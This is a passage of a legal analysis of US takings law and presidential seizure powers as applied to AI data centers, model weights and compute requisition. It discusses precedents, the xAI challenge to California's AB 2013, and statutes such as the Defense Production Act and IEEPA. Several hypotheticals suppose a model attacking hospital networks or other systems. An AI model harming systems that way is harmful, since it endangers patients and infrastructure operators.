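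An AI accelerator left idle for 32 months may have lost more than half its useful life, and newer models will have lowered the market value of what remains. An owner should therefore ask the court to compare the length of a ban with the working life of the chips. This comparison seems fair for equipment that ages quickly, but the Supreme Court has never adopted it.

A company's expectations also depend on when it bought its hardware. A company that ordered accelerators in 2021 had little reason to expect a federal limit on training runs, while one buying in late 2026 has had years of bills and executive orders as warning.

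### Why the remedy is usually money

An owner who proves that a requisition is a taking is entitled to compensation but not to the return of the cluster. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said courts should not block an authorized taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards, and it repeated this in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019).

Large claims against the United States go to the Court of Federal Claims, as the irrigation cases did. There is no jury, and the owner has six years to sue. The court can award money with interest but generally can't order an agency to return the machines. An owner who argues that the government had no authority to seize them must ask a federal district court for an injunction instead.

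Compensation claims can also take many years to resolve. The Klamath farmers lost theirs after 18 years. The government seized the Pewee coal company's mine in 1943, and the Supreme Court decided the company's claim in 1951. The accelerators in a similar case would probably be scrap by the time it ended. That gives developers another reason to contest the government's authority before seeking compensation.

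### What owners received in wartime

The closest precedents for requisitioned compute come from the two world wars. In December 1917 the government requisitioned all the electricity that a power company at Niagara Falls could produce. To produce it, the company needed the water that International Paper had a right to draw from the power company's canal, so International Paper's mill lost its water and stood idle for much of 1918. Government lawyers argued that the government had taken nothing from the mill. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), Justice Holmes wrote that International Paper had owned the use of the water and the government had taken all of it. The government had to pay International Paper, even though it had addressed its order to the power company.

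A data center operator could lose its grid power in the same way if the government wanted that power for a military cluster. International Paper won because it had a property right in the water under New York law. An operator with only an ordinary electricity contract would have a weaker claim to compensation.

*United States v. General Motors* (1945) affects how much the government must pay for temporary use. The government wanted a warehouse for a year, but General Motors had leased it for 20 and filled it with car parts. The Supreme Court based compensation on what a short-term tenant would pay General Motors to move out and hand over the space, rather than on a share of the lower long-term rent for an empty warehouse. Moving costs could therefore count as evidence of the price. The Court also required payment for equipment that the government destroyed. Cloud companies usually charge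 more for short-term use than under contracts lasting several years, so the owner of a cluster would want the short-term price.

In 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, to wash soldiers' clothes, and kept it for more than three years. The company had no other plant and had to stop serving its customers. Courts don't normally make the government pay for customers lost in a taking, because a business can reopen elsewhere and try to keep them. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), a 5–4 majority made an exception. The owner expected its plant back and could hardly build another to use in the meantime, so the government also had to pay for any lasting damage to its customer base. CoreWeave could make the same argument if its customers signed with competitors during a six-month requisition, unless it had spare capacity to offer them.

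The seizure of the coal mines in 1943 was less disruptive. President Roosevelt ordered it to end a strike, and Pewee Coal's managers kept running its mine on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court still held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that this was a taking, but Pewee received only $2,241.26, for its losses from a wage increase the government had imposed. Putting a federal official in charge of a data center could likewise be a taking even if the same employees kept running it, but the owner would receive little compensation if it kept collecting its usual income.

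Several parties could claim compensation for one seizure. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers held liens on unfinished boats, which let them claim the boats if the builder didn't pay. When the government took the boats, the suppliers could no longer enforce their liens, and the Court held that the government had to compensate them. A lender with a claim on accelerators would be in a similar position, but it could recover no more than its interest was worth.

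### A halt to training

In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close so that miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The order lasted until the middle of 1945, and the owners kept possession of their mines and equipment throughout. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, seeing little practical difference between closing the mines to obtain their workers and taking over the mines.

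The gold mine case is the most important wartime precedent on whether the government would owe compensation for halting frontier training. An order to stop training at Denton would leave CoreWeave with its chips and Core Scientific with its building. Both companies would still have other ways to earn money, which the mine owners did not. On these facts, the companies' claim for compensation would be weaker than the mine owners'.

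CoreWeave would have two good replies. First, the Court stressed that total war requires strict control of nearly all resources, and the government would have to defend a peacetime halt under *Penn Central* without that argument. Second, the gold was still in the ground in 1945, but accelerators steadily lose value while idle. I expect these points to matter only if the halt lasted for years or covered almost every profitable use.

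The government could weaken its case against paying the owner if it used the computing capacity it had freed. When it closed gold mines during World War II, it did not put its own workers in them. If officials stopped a company's training run and then ran their own jobs on the same accelerators, the case would look like that of the Omaha laundry the Army took over during the war, for which the government had to pay the owner.

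### The cloud customer's lost contract

A company called Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from Allegheny Steel at a below-market price. In 1917 the government requisitioned Allegheny's entire production of steel plate for the following year, and Omnia lost the steel and the profit it would have made. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken Allegheny's steel and had frustrated Omnia's contract without acquiring it.

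Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX at the Memphis sites, which puts it in much the same position as Omnia. If the government requisitioned the chips there, whoever owned them could claim compensation, but Anthropic probably could not. It might not have a claim against SpaceX either, because commercial contracts often excuse a supplier when government orders prevent it from delivering. Customers may therefore bear much of the cost of a requisition, even though the government pays the owner.

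The result could change if the government took over the contract itself. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), the government requisitioned an unfinished ship, along with the buyer's rights under its contract with the shipyard. The Court held that the government had put itself in the buyer's place and so had to pay the buyer. An order would come close to this if it required SpaceX to give Anthropic's reserved capacity to the Pentagon on Anthropic's terms, or if it let the Pentagon use credit for Anthropic's past payments.

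A customer can also protect itself through the terms of its contract. General Motors recovered compensation because it had a lease. A developer that leases specific machines has a better argument than one that buys computing time on any chips the cloud company chooses. But a court would value only what remained of the lease, which might be little if either side could end the deal at short notice, as at Memphis.

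### What six months of compute might cost

Suppose the government requisitions 10,000 accelerators for 4,380 hours, which is half a year, and the market rent is $3 an hour for each. Compensation would be:

10,000 × 4,380 × $3 = $131.4 million.

The $3 hourly price is an assumption, and each dollar above or below it changes the award by $43.8 million. A court would need evidence of what customers were paying for similar chips, with a similar network, at the time of the requisition.

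Construction costs give a rough check. Epoch AI's estimates for Denton are $9.9 billion for computing capacity equal to 253,000 H100s, or about $39,100 per H100. Spread evenly over an assumed five-year life, that is $0.89 an hour. This excludes electricity, staff, interest and profit, so it is far below a market rent. The difference is roughly what an owner could lose if a court let the government pay only for wear on the equipment.

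| Hourly value per accelerator | All 10,000 for half a year | A fifth of them for half a year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.89 (cost of the Denton site over five years) | $39.1 million | $7.8 million |
| $2 | $87.6 million | $17.5 million |
| $3 | $131.4 million | $26.3 million |
| $4 | $175.2 million | $35.0 million |

Two adjustments could substantially reduce the payment. Cloud prices normally include electricity, cooling and staff, so the government would owe less if it supplied these itself. And in *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a requisitioned tugboat, the Supreme Court held that the government need not pay for a price increase caused by its own wartime demand. If federal demand had pushed the price of computing time from $3 to $4, the owner might receive only $3.

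The owner could also claim compensation for damage to the machines and, under *Kimball Laundry*, perhaps for the lasting loss of customers. It probably couldn't recover the profit it would have made by releasing a model six months earlier, because courts award compensation for the property the government took and generally not for what the owner had hoped to do with it.

Now suppose the government doesn't take the cluster but orders its owner to keep a fifth of it idle for the same six months. At $3 an hour, the 2,000 idle accelerators would have earned $26.3 million. The government would have owed about that much if it had requisitioned them, but it would probably owe nothing for keeping them idle, because the owner can still use the other 8,000 and the cluster loses only 2% of its total hours over a five-year life.

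Idling the whole cluster for six months would cost the owner $131.4 million in rent, the same as the requisition, but would take up only a tenth of the cluster's lifetime hours. Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, the owner would probably lose that claim too. The first six months are worth more than the last six, when newer chips are available, so the share of value lost is more than a tenth, but it would have to be much higher before a court was likely to find a taking.

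### Weights as trade secrets

The government may want the model more than the hardware. Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that model weights qualify as trade secrets, meaning information that has value because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. He also argues that weights have little other protection. Copyright requires human authorship, and weights result from a mathematical process. Patents cover only some specific inventions, and a federal appeals court held in 2006 that a patent owner can't bring a takings claim when the government infringes the patent.

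*Monsanto* is the main Supreme Court case on trade secrets as property. Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data, and the agency could use that data to assess competitors' products. Under the pesticide statute in force from 1972 to 1978, the government promised to keep trade secrets confidential. The Court held that breaking this promise could be a taking. It rejected the claim for data that Monsanto submitted after Congress changed the statute in 1978, because the company by then knew what the agency might do with it.

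The wording of a law on AI testing could therefore decide a claim worth billions of dollars. If Congress required developers to give their weights to a testing agency and promised to keep them secret, the government would have to compensate a developer whose weights the agency later passed to a competitor. Musser suggests that lawmakers leave out the promise, but says scholars disagree about whether this would be enough to avoid payment. Some argue that a government can't make a company give up its property as a condition of getting a license.

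*Horne* gives that objection some force. The raisin program's defenders had relied on *Monsanto*, and Chief Justice John Roberts replied that raisins are a healthy snack, while pesticides are dangerous. The government can't demand property in exchange for the right to sell an ordinary product. A developer would want to be treated like the raisin growers, but a government with good evidence that the model could help someone make a weapon would have a decent argument for treating it like a pesticide.

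The clearest case for payment is when the government publishes a model's weights, because publication ends their secrecy. If the government instead copied the weights for its own use and kept the copy secret, the developer could still sell access to its model, but it would lose control over the government's use and perhaps lose a very large customer. The Supreme Court hasn't said whether that is a taking or how to calculate compensation. The fee for a comparable license would be a sensible starting point, but no one has ever sold one.

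### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, is an early test of these arguments. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, points out in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that developers don't have to publish weights or source code.

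xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that the summary would reveal trade secrets about how it chooses and processes data. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the company claimed a per se taking (one that requires payment without any balancing), because publication would destroy its right to keep others from the information. Its fallback was a claim under *Penn Central*. The company also raised free-speech and vagueness objections.

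Unlike most owners with a takings claim, xAI asked for an injunction. It had some precedent in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that would have led to the publication of cigarette ingredients. Musser reports that the court struck down the statute because it gave tobacco companies no way to get compensation. He also reports that no other court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The judges in the majority disagreed about whether publication was a taking because it was a total loss or because it failed the *Penn Central* test.

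On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the California law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found the complaint too abstract. xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, but hadn't said that its own were unique or that it cleaned data in an unusual way. It had also published a short summary the day after suing, which it said revealed no secrets. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), the judge accepted that dataset details could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. A more specific complaint might therefore do better.

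Writing before the ruling, Hattingh (2026) doubts in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that xAI's claim would do much better. A company can say that it filters its data without revealing how, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. He also argues that xAI had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, because the industry was so new that xAI should have expected regulation. California's weak point is that the law reaches back to models released since 2022, because a company can't undo a release, though it can avoid a future duty by leaving the market.

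xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court had recently rejected a similar claim in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), about an Oregon law that makes drug companies report pricing information. Oregon can publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) explains that the court relied on the drug industry's long history of regulation, which should have warned companies that they might have to disclose such information. Even the judge who dissented on free speech agreed that the takings claim failed.

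The property-law blog Inverse Condemnation objects that this reasoning uses heavy regulation to justify more of it. The criticism is fair, and the reasoning also fits AI less well because AI developers have worked without such rules for most of their history. The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. One of their questions, listed in SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, is whether companies in highly regulated industries automatically lack a reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret. xAI filed a brief in support in March, and in June the Court asked for the federal government's opinion (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

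The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. The judges appeared skeptical of the company's case (Atkins 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*), though one asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The appeal is only about temporary relief. Judge Bernal has paused his proceedings until the appeal is over, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

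Even if xAI lost completely, we could infer little about how courts would treat model weights. Disclosing a summary of data sources gives away much less than disclosing the finished model, and developers have guarded their best weights from the beginning.

### Contraband and national security

The government might argue that it owes nothing, however large the loss, because the property is dangerous or because national security requires the measure. Both arguments came up in the debate over TikTok. In April 2024 Congress required the app's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell its American business or lose access to the United States. TikTok claimed that this was a taking. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in December 2024, reasoning that TikTok had not lost everything because it could still be sold. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge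 and didn't consider compensation. Neither court decided when danger or national security excuses the government from paying.

The contraband exception is older than the modern tests. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas could ban the production of alcohol without paying a brewer whose plant lost most of its value. Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to machines. South Carolina banned video poker machines after decades of legal use, and Maryland banned devices that make guns fire faster. The federal appeals court for the region rejected takings claims from owners in both states, saying that owners of such property should expect strict rules.

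*Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988) is a closer analogy to frontier AI. The federal government had encouraged private companies to build a plant in South Carolina for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. After the companies had spent more than $200 million, later administrations stopped the project because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons. The appeals court refused compensation, holding that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public. The government has also encouraged AI developers to build, so this case should worry them.

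However, nuclear fuel was under strict federal control from the start, and accelerators are general-purpose machines that also forecast weather and edit video. A ban on one dangerous kind of training would fit the exception much better than a ban on owning the chips. If Congress could avoid payment just by calling something contraband, the Takings Clause would not protect much. Courts should therefore weigh the danger under *Penn Central*, as a reason the owner should have expected the rule, and should require the government to produce evidence of the danger.

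The same approach makes sense for national security. In the *Legal Tender Cases* (1871), the Supreme Court observed that wars and embargoes can ruin a business without giving its owner a right to compensation. A later appeals court applied this reasoning to American engineers who lost their contracts in Libya because of sanctions. The engineers had known that relations with Libya were getting worse. An exporter of accelerators to China would also struggle to argue that it had no warning.

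But these were restrictions on what people could do. When the government itself has used private property for defense, it has usually had to pay. In *Portsmouth Harbor Land & Hotel Co. v. United States* (1922), the Supreme Court held that repeatedly firing coastal guns over a hotel's land in Maine could be a taking, although training gunners is plainly a matter of national security. The Army also paid for its use of the laundry in Omaha.

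The main exception is destruction in an emergency. In December 1941 the Army blew up oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing for the terminals. The same rule might cover a cluster that the government destroyed to prevent its capture, or to stop a model that was already attacking other systems. The rule would be much harder to apply if officials only expected a model to become dangerous.

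The contraband argument would be weakest if the government kept the chips running. Kansas closed Mugler's brewery but didn't take it over to brew beer for the state. If a government seized accelerators as too dangerous for private hands and then used them to train its own model, it would be taking the use of the chips for itself, and it would have to pay the owner for that use.

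## Can the president seize data centers without a new law?

In peacetime, the president mostly cannot seize data centers without a new law. The president has no general power to take private property, however urgent the reason, so a seizure needs a statute that authorizes it. Congress wrote the existing statutes to cover weapons plants, telephone lines and foreign assets, and none fits a data center well. War, or a credible threat of it, would give the president more legal options, though a court might still doubt that they cover computing.

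### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a national strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on April 9. President Harry Truman thought a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons, so a few hours before the deadline he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told each company's president to stay on as operating manager for the United States. The order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, let the companies keep collecting revenue and paying dividends unless Sawyer directed otherwise.

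The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Government lawyers didn't claim that a statute authorized the seizure. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the lawyers admitted that Truman had not met those conditions, and called the procedure in one statute "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labor disputes.

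Black also found no authority for the seizure in the Constitution. He held that the president's command of the armed forces didn't allow him to take private property to keep a strike from stopping production, and that his duty to carry out laws didn't allow him to make them. Black had no doubt that Congress could have authorized the seizure. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the president could keep the mills running until Congress decided what to do. Truman had reported to Congress twice, and it had taken no action. Vinson's argument has some appeal when a crisis moves faster than Congress, but Congress had already set procedures for seizing plants, and Truman had bypassed them.

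The government also argued that the companies didn't need an injunction because they could claim compensation later. Black replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether the United States must pay for property that officials take unlawfully. An owner who waits for compensation after an unauthorized seizure might therefore never get it.

An injunction can also come too late. The trial court issued one after three weeks, but an appeals court suspended it the same day, so the government held the steel mills for almost eight weeks. If the government held a data center that long, it could copy a developer's model weights or ruin the schedule of a training run, and returning the data center would not undo either harm.

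### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence. Jackson argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the subject, and he described three situations. An order to occupy CoreWeave's data halls in Denton could fall into any of them.

In the first, Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, and the president's authority is "at its maximum". Suppose a statute let the president take the plant of any company that refused a valid order for military supplies, and the company had refused one. Anyone challenging the seizure would have to overcome a strong presumption that it was lawful.

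In Jackson's second category, Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. He called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. Suppose a model running at Denton was attacking hospital networks, and federal officers entered the building to cut the power for a few hours. The president could argue that Congress had never considered such a case. That argument might be enough to justify a few hours, but it would be much less convincing if the officers were still there a month later.

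In the third, the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, and his power is "at its lowest ebb". An order to occupy the Denton data center because CoreWeave asked too much for military computing would probably belong here. Congress has already set conditions for obtaining supplies from an unwilling company, and the president would be ignoring them.

Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category. Congress had provided for taking plants that refused compulsory government orders, for condemning facilities the government needed, and for handling strikes that threatened the wider economy. Truman had used none of these. The government pointed to President Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant in California in June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war. Jackson had defended that seizure as attorney general. He answered that a judge couldn't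 treat an advocate's statements as legal authority, even if the judge had been that advocate. He also thought the cases differed because the aircraft company already had binding contracts to supply the government.

### How courts read a claimed power now

Since a president needs a statute to seize data centers, most disputes would be about what the statute means. Courts used to accept, in most cases, a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. They can still give weight to an agency's view, and Congress can still leave some choices to an official. But if the Commerce Department announced that a data center was a "plant" under a 1948 statute, a court would not have to agree.

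The major questions doctrine gives judges another reason to be skeptical. When the executive branch claims a power of great economic and political significance, the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), for instance, the Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let the government cancel $430 billion of loans.

The most recent test was *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The government argued that the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property allowed the tariffs. The Court held 6–3 that the act doesn't authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that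 regulating isn't normally understood to include taxing, and that no president had found a tariff power in the act in its half century.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains. Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts of John Roberts's opinion that used it. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text. Roberts also rejected an exception for emergency statutes, quoting Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". That passage had only three votes, so it doesn't bind lower courts. The dissenters, Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine.

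In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* (Notice & Comment), Max Sarinsky of New York University counts at least five justices, and probably six, who would not apply the major questions doctrine on economic and political significance alone. They would also require the claimed power to be new and to transform the official's role. Taking the country's largest clusters under a law about telephone wires would very likely meet that test, but taking one building to fill one military order might not. The tariff case is an imperfect guide because Roberts relied heavily on Congress's exclusive power to tax. Still, all six justices in the majority read an emergency statute closely despite the president's claims of urgency, and a data center owner would want a court to do the same.

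### The requisition power that lapsed

Title II of the Defense Production Act, passed in September 1950 and no longer in force, would have fitted compute quite well. It let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities for national defense if the need was "immediate and impending" and the government had exhausted other ways of getting the property on fair terms. The government also had to pay just compensation. Accelerators are plainly equipment, and the title didn't require the owner to have disobeyed an order first.

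Congress let the requisition title expire in 1953. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed only three of the act's original seven titles that year, including the one that lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. It has renewed the act dozens of times since without restoring the requisition power.

Congress once gave presidents a general requisition power, let it expire, and kept narrower powers with their own conditions. A president might argue that the expired law amounts to congressional silence, which would put a new requisition in Jackson's middle category, but that seems wrong given this history. Letting a law expire is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than voting down a proposal, as Congress did in 1947, but a court would probably still treat a general requisition as an attempt to get around the conditions on the narrower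 powers.

### Taking a plant that refuses an order

The broadest surviving power that doesn't require war is 50 U.S.C. 3816, or *Utilization of industry* in the U.S. Code. Congress passed it in 1948 as part of the law on the military draft. It works in stages:

1. The president decides that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials". Congress must already have authorized their purchase exclusively for the armed forces or for the atomic energy program.
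2. The government places an order with a company whose plant, mine or "other facility" can produce them. The company must give the order whatever priority the president sets.
3. If the company refuses or fails to deliver, the president may take "immediate possession" of its facility and operate it to produce what the government needs.
4. The government pays "fair and just compensation", as a price for the goods or as rent for the facility.

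Willful refusal is also a felony, with up to three years in prison or a fine of up to $50,000.

The main difficulty for compute is that the law covers "articles or materials", and computing time is a service. After the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in 2026, Lawfare made a similar point, that the act's core powers were designed for steel mills and tank factories. The government could try ordering a finished product, such as a model trained only for military use, and argue that a cluster is a facility that produces models. A model is a file of numbers, which isn't what Congress had in mind in 1948, though courts do apply old words to new things. An order to Nvidia for chips would fit the text much better, but the power would then reach Nvidia's plants, not its customers' data centers.

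Split ownership narrows the power further, because the president may take only a facility "of such person", meaning whoever refused the order. If Anthropic refused, he could not take SpaceX's buildings in Memphis, and if CoreWeave refused, he could not take Core Scientific's building at Denton.

For any order above $25 million, the president must also notify the armed services committees of both houses and wait for 60 days of continuous session, during which either house may veto the order. The veto is probably invalid, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house can't block executive action alone, but the notice and waiting requirements may remain in force. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, $25 million would rent 10,000 accelerators for about five weeks, so an order for a serious training run would almost certainly exceed that amount.

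Finally, the statute lets the government operate a plant "for the production of" military goods, which would not help a president who wanted to halt a dangerous training run.

A second plant-seizure statute, *Industrial mobilization* in the U.S. Code, has no $25 million rule but applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". It lets the president order "necessary products or materials". If a company refuses, he may take, for a fair rent, any plant that makes arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or that could readily be converted to make them. "Supplies" might cover slightly more than "articles or materials", but the plant must still manufacture them.

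### Soldiers in the office

The legality of one wartime seizure depended on almost exactly this question of what counts as production. In 1944 Montgomery Ward, a Chicago retailer and mail-order company, defied the federal board that settled wartime labor disputes. The government seized the business in April, and soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. The government soon gave the business back, but Roosevelt ordered a larger seizure in December, and the Army took over stores and warehouses in several cities.

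The statute he used covered facilities equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of things useful to the war. A federal judge held in January 1945 that it did not apply to Ward, which distributed goods that others had made. An appeals court reversed, reading "production" to include distribution. The Army returned the property before the Supreme Court could decide the question. The appeals court's reading would help a president who claimed that a cloud company produces materials. Judges today would probably find the trial judge's narrower reading more natural, especially outside a world war.

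The takeover of the railroads was calmer. President Woodrow Wilson took them over in December 1917 under a statute that allowed it in wartime. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the lines as one system and kept most of the existing managers. Congress then guaranteed each company an annual payment based on its average operating income over the previous three years. The companies got their railroads back in March 1920, more than a year after the fighting ended.

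When the government has taken possession, it has therefore sometimes only taken over giving orders to the managers, and sometimes put troops in the building. To keep a data center running, it would need something close to the railroad arrangement. Soldiers could occupy the halls at Denton, but running a large training job takes engineers who know the system and hold its passwords. The 1948 statute imposes duties on the company that receives the order, but doesn't require individual engineers to stay. The government would need far less help if it only wanted to shut the site down.

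### The wartime communications power

Section 606 of the Communications Act, *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* in the U.S. Code, is sometimes called the president's internet "kill switch". It has separate rules for radio and for wires.

The radio power is easier to use. The president can invoke it by proclaiming that there is a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. He may then close radio stations, remove their equipment, or let a federal department use them for just compensation. The Justice Department once advised that he could use this power to take over the country's radio stations, or just to block particular messages.

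The radio power also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation across a very wide range of frequencies, but only if they are suitable "as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added those words in 1951 to deal with signals that enemy aircraft might follow. An accelerator technically emits such radiation, but a pilot couldn't navigate by it. The government might close a satellite dish on a data center's roof, but the radio power wouldn't reach the computers inside.

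Congress added the wire power in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. According to a report to Congress on the bill, the president had held a similar power in the First World War, but that power was no longer in force. To use the wire power, the president must proclaim a "state or threat of war involving the United States", so an ordinary national emergency isn't enough. The president may then close any "facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment, or have a federal department use or control it. The power lasts at most six months after the war or threat ends.

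Whether a data center counts as a wire communication facility depends on the statutory definition. The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934) defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, including all facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission". Government lawyers could argue that a data center's servers are such apparatus because they receive messages over cables, process them and send back replies. This argument is plausible for a site that hosts email, but somewhat less so for one that runs a chatbot, because the computing is the service and the cables only deliver it.

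The argument for seizure is weakest for a training cluster. The statute covers facilities that are incidental to transmission, but a cluster's chips send enormous amounts of data over cables only to support the computing. The section also lets the president suspend the Federal Communications Commission's rules for the same facilities he can take over, and the commission doesn't regulate AI clusters. No president has used the section on a computing facility, and a court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably want clearer language. The government would have a better case for cutting the site's outside connections, which would end remote access but could leave a training run going.

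The section provides compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but not when it closes one. For use or control, the president calculates just compensation and asks Congress for the money. An owner who rejects the figure gets 75% of it and can sue for the rest. If the offer were $131.4 million, the earlier estimate for 10,000 accelerators over six months, the owner would get about $98.6 million up front. An owner whose facility was closed would have to bring a claim under the Fifth Amendment, and the closed gold mines are a discouraging precedent.

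### Property with a foreign interest

IEEPA, the act in the tariff case, is the emergency power presidents use most readily. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* requires the president to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Even in peacetime, he may then block, regulate, "direct and compel" or prohibit transactions in property, including its use, if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in it.

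If a Chinese company owned accelerators in a Texas data center, the president could freeze them under this act as soon as he declared a suitable emergency. The company would still own the accelerators but couldn't sell or use them without a license, and the act doesn't provide for compensation.

An American owner is much better protected, but "any interest" is broad. Foreign investors hold shares in AI companies (Japan's SoftBank has a large stake in OpenAI), foreign banks lend against chips, and foreign customers rent computing time. Government lawyers could argue that such a link lets the president "direct and compel" the use of a whole cluster. There is good reason to doubt that reading, because the foreign-interest requirement would then exclude almost no large company. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court described the act's verbs as ways to sanction foreign actors or control domestic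 ones engaged in foreign commerce, and a small foreign shareholding in an American company's data center hardly makes every training run foreign commerce.

Congress also dealt with confiscation separately. The president may confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only if the property belongs to a foreign person, organization or country that he determines took part in or aided the hostilities or attack. If the general power to "direct and compel" already let him take ownership, those limits would be pointless.

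The act also excludes "informational materials", such as publications, films and artworks, from its limits on imports and exports. Federal judges relied partly on that exclusion in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok under the act. A developer might argue that model weights are informational materials too. The government could answer that the exclusion doesn't cover certain items under export control.

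### What needs a war

Two narrower powers apply in peacetime. The president may take possession of a federally licensed hydroelectric project when "the safety of the United States demands it", under *Temporary use by Government of project works for national safety* in the U.S. Code. That would give him electricity for a cluster but no chips. Agencies can also acquire land from unwilling owners through the courts, if Congress has authorized and funded the acquisition. A military department might get a data center's site this way, but most of the accelerators would count as personal property, which ordinary land condemnation doesn't cover.

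| Power | Is war needed? | Likely use against a data center | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's constitutional authority alone | Not settled for a sudden attack | At most a very short emergency action | None specified |
| Requisition title of the Defense Production Act | Expired in 1953 | None | Formerly just compensation |
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | No, but the company must first refuse or fail to fill a valid order | Possession to make military goods, if a model or computing counts as "articles or materials" | Fair rent |
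| Industrial mobilization statute | War, or war "imminent" | Much the same, with no $25 million rule | Fair rent |
| Wire power in section 606 | War or "threat of war" | Cutting outside connections; perhaps taking over some cloud sites | Just compensation for use, none promised for closure |
| IEEPA | No for freezing property, yes for confiscation | Freezing foreign-owned chips or accounts | None specified |

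The president usually decides where the line between peace and war falls, so it is less firm than the table suggests. In 1950 Truman took over the railroads under the wartime statute that Wilson had used, although Congress never declared war over Korea. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court treated the president as the judge of whether an invasion threatened. A confrontation over Taiwan could easily lead a president to proclaim a threat of war, and judges would be reluctant to say he was wrong. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts couldn't review the declaration of an emergency, and the challengers won without having to disprove either of Trump's emergencies. The owner of a seized data center would likewise do better to argue that the statute doesn't cover the property or that the government skipped a required step.

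Seizing data centers is therefore a poor first choice for a president who wants computing power in peacetime. A rated order under the Defense Production Act would be easier for a court to uphold, because the owner would keep control of the machines and the act expressly covers services.

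## What can the Defense Production Act compel?

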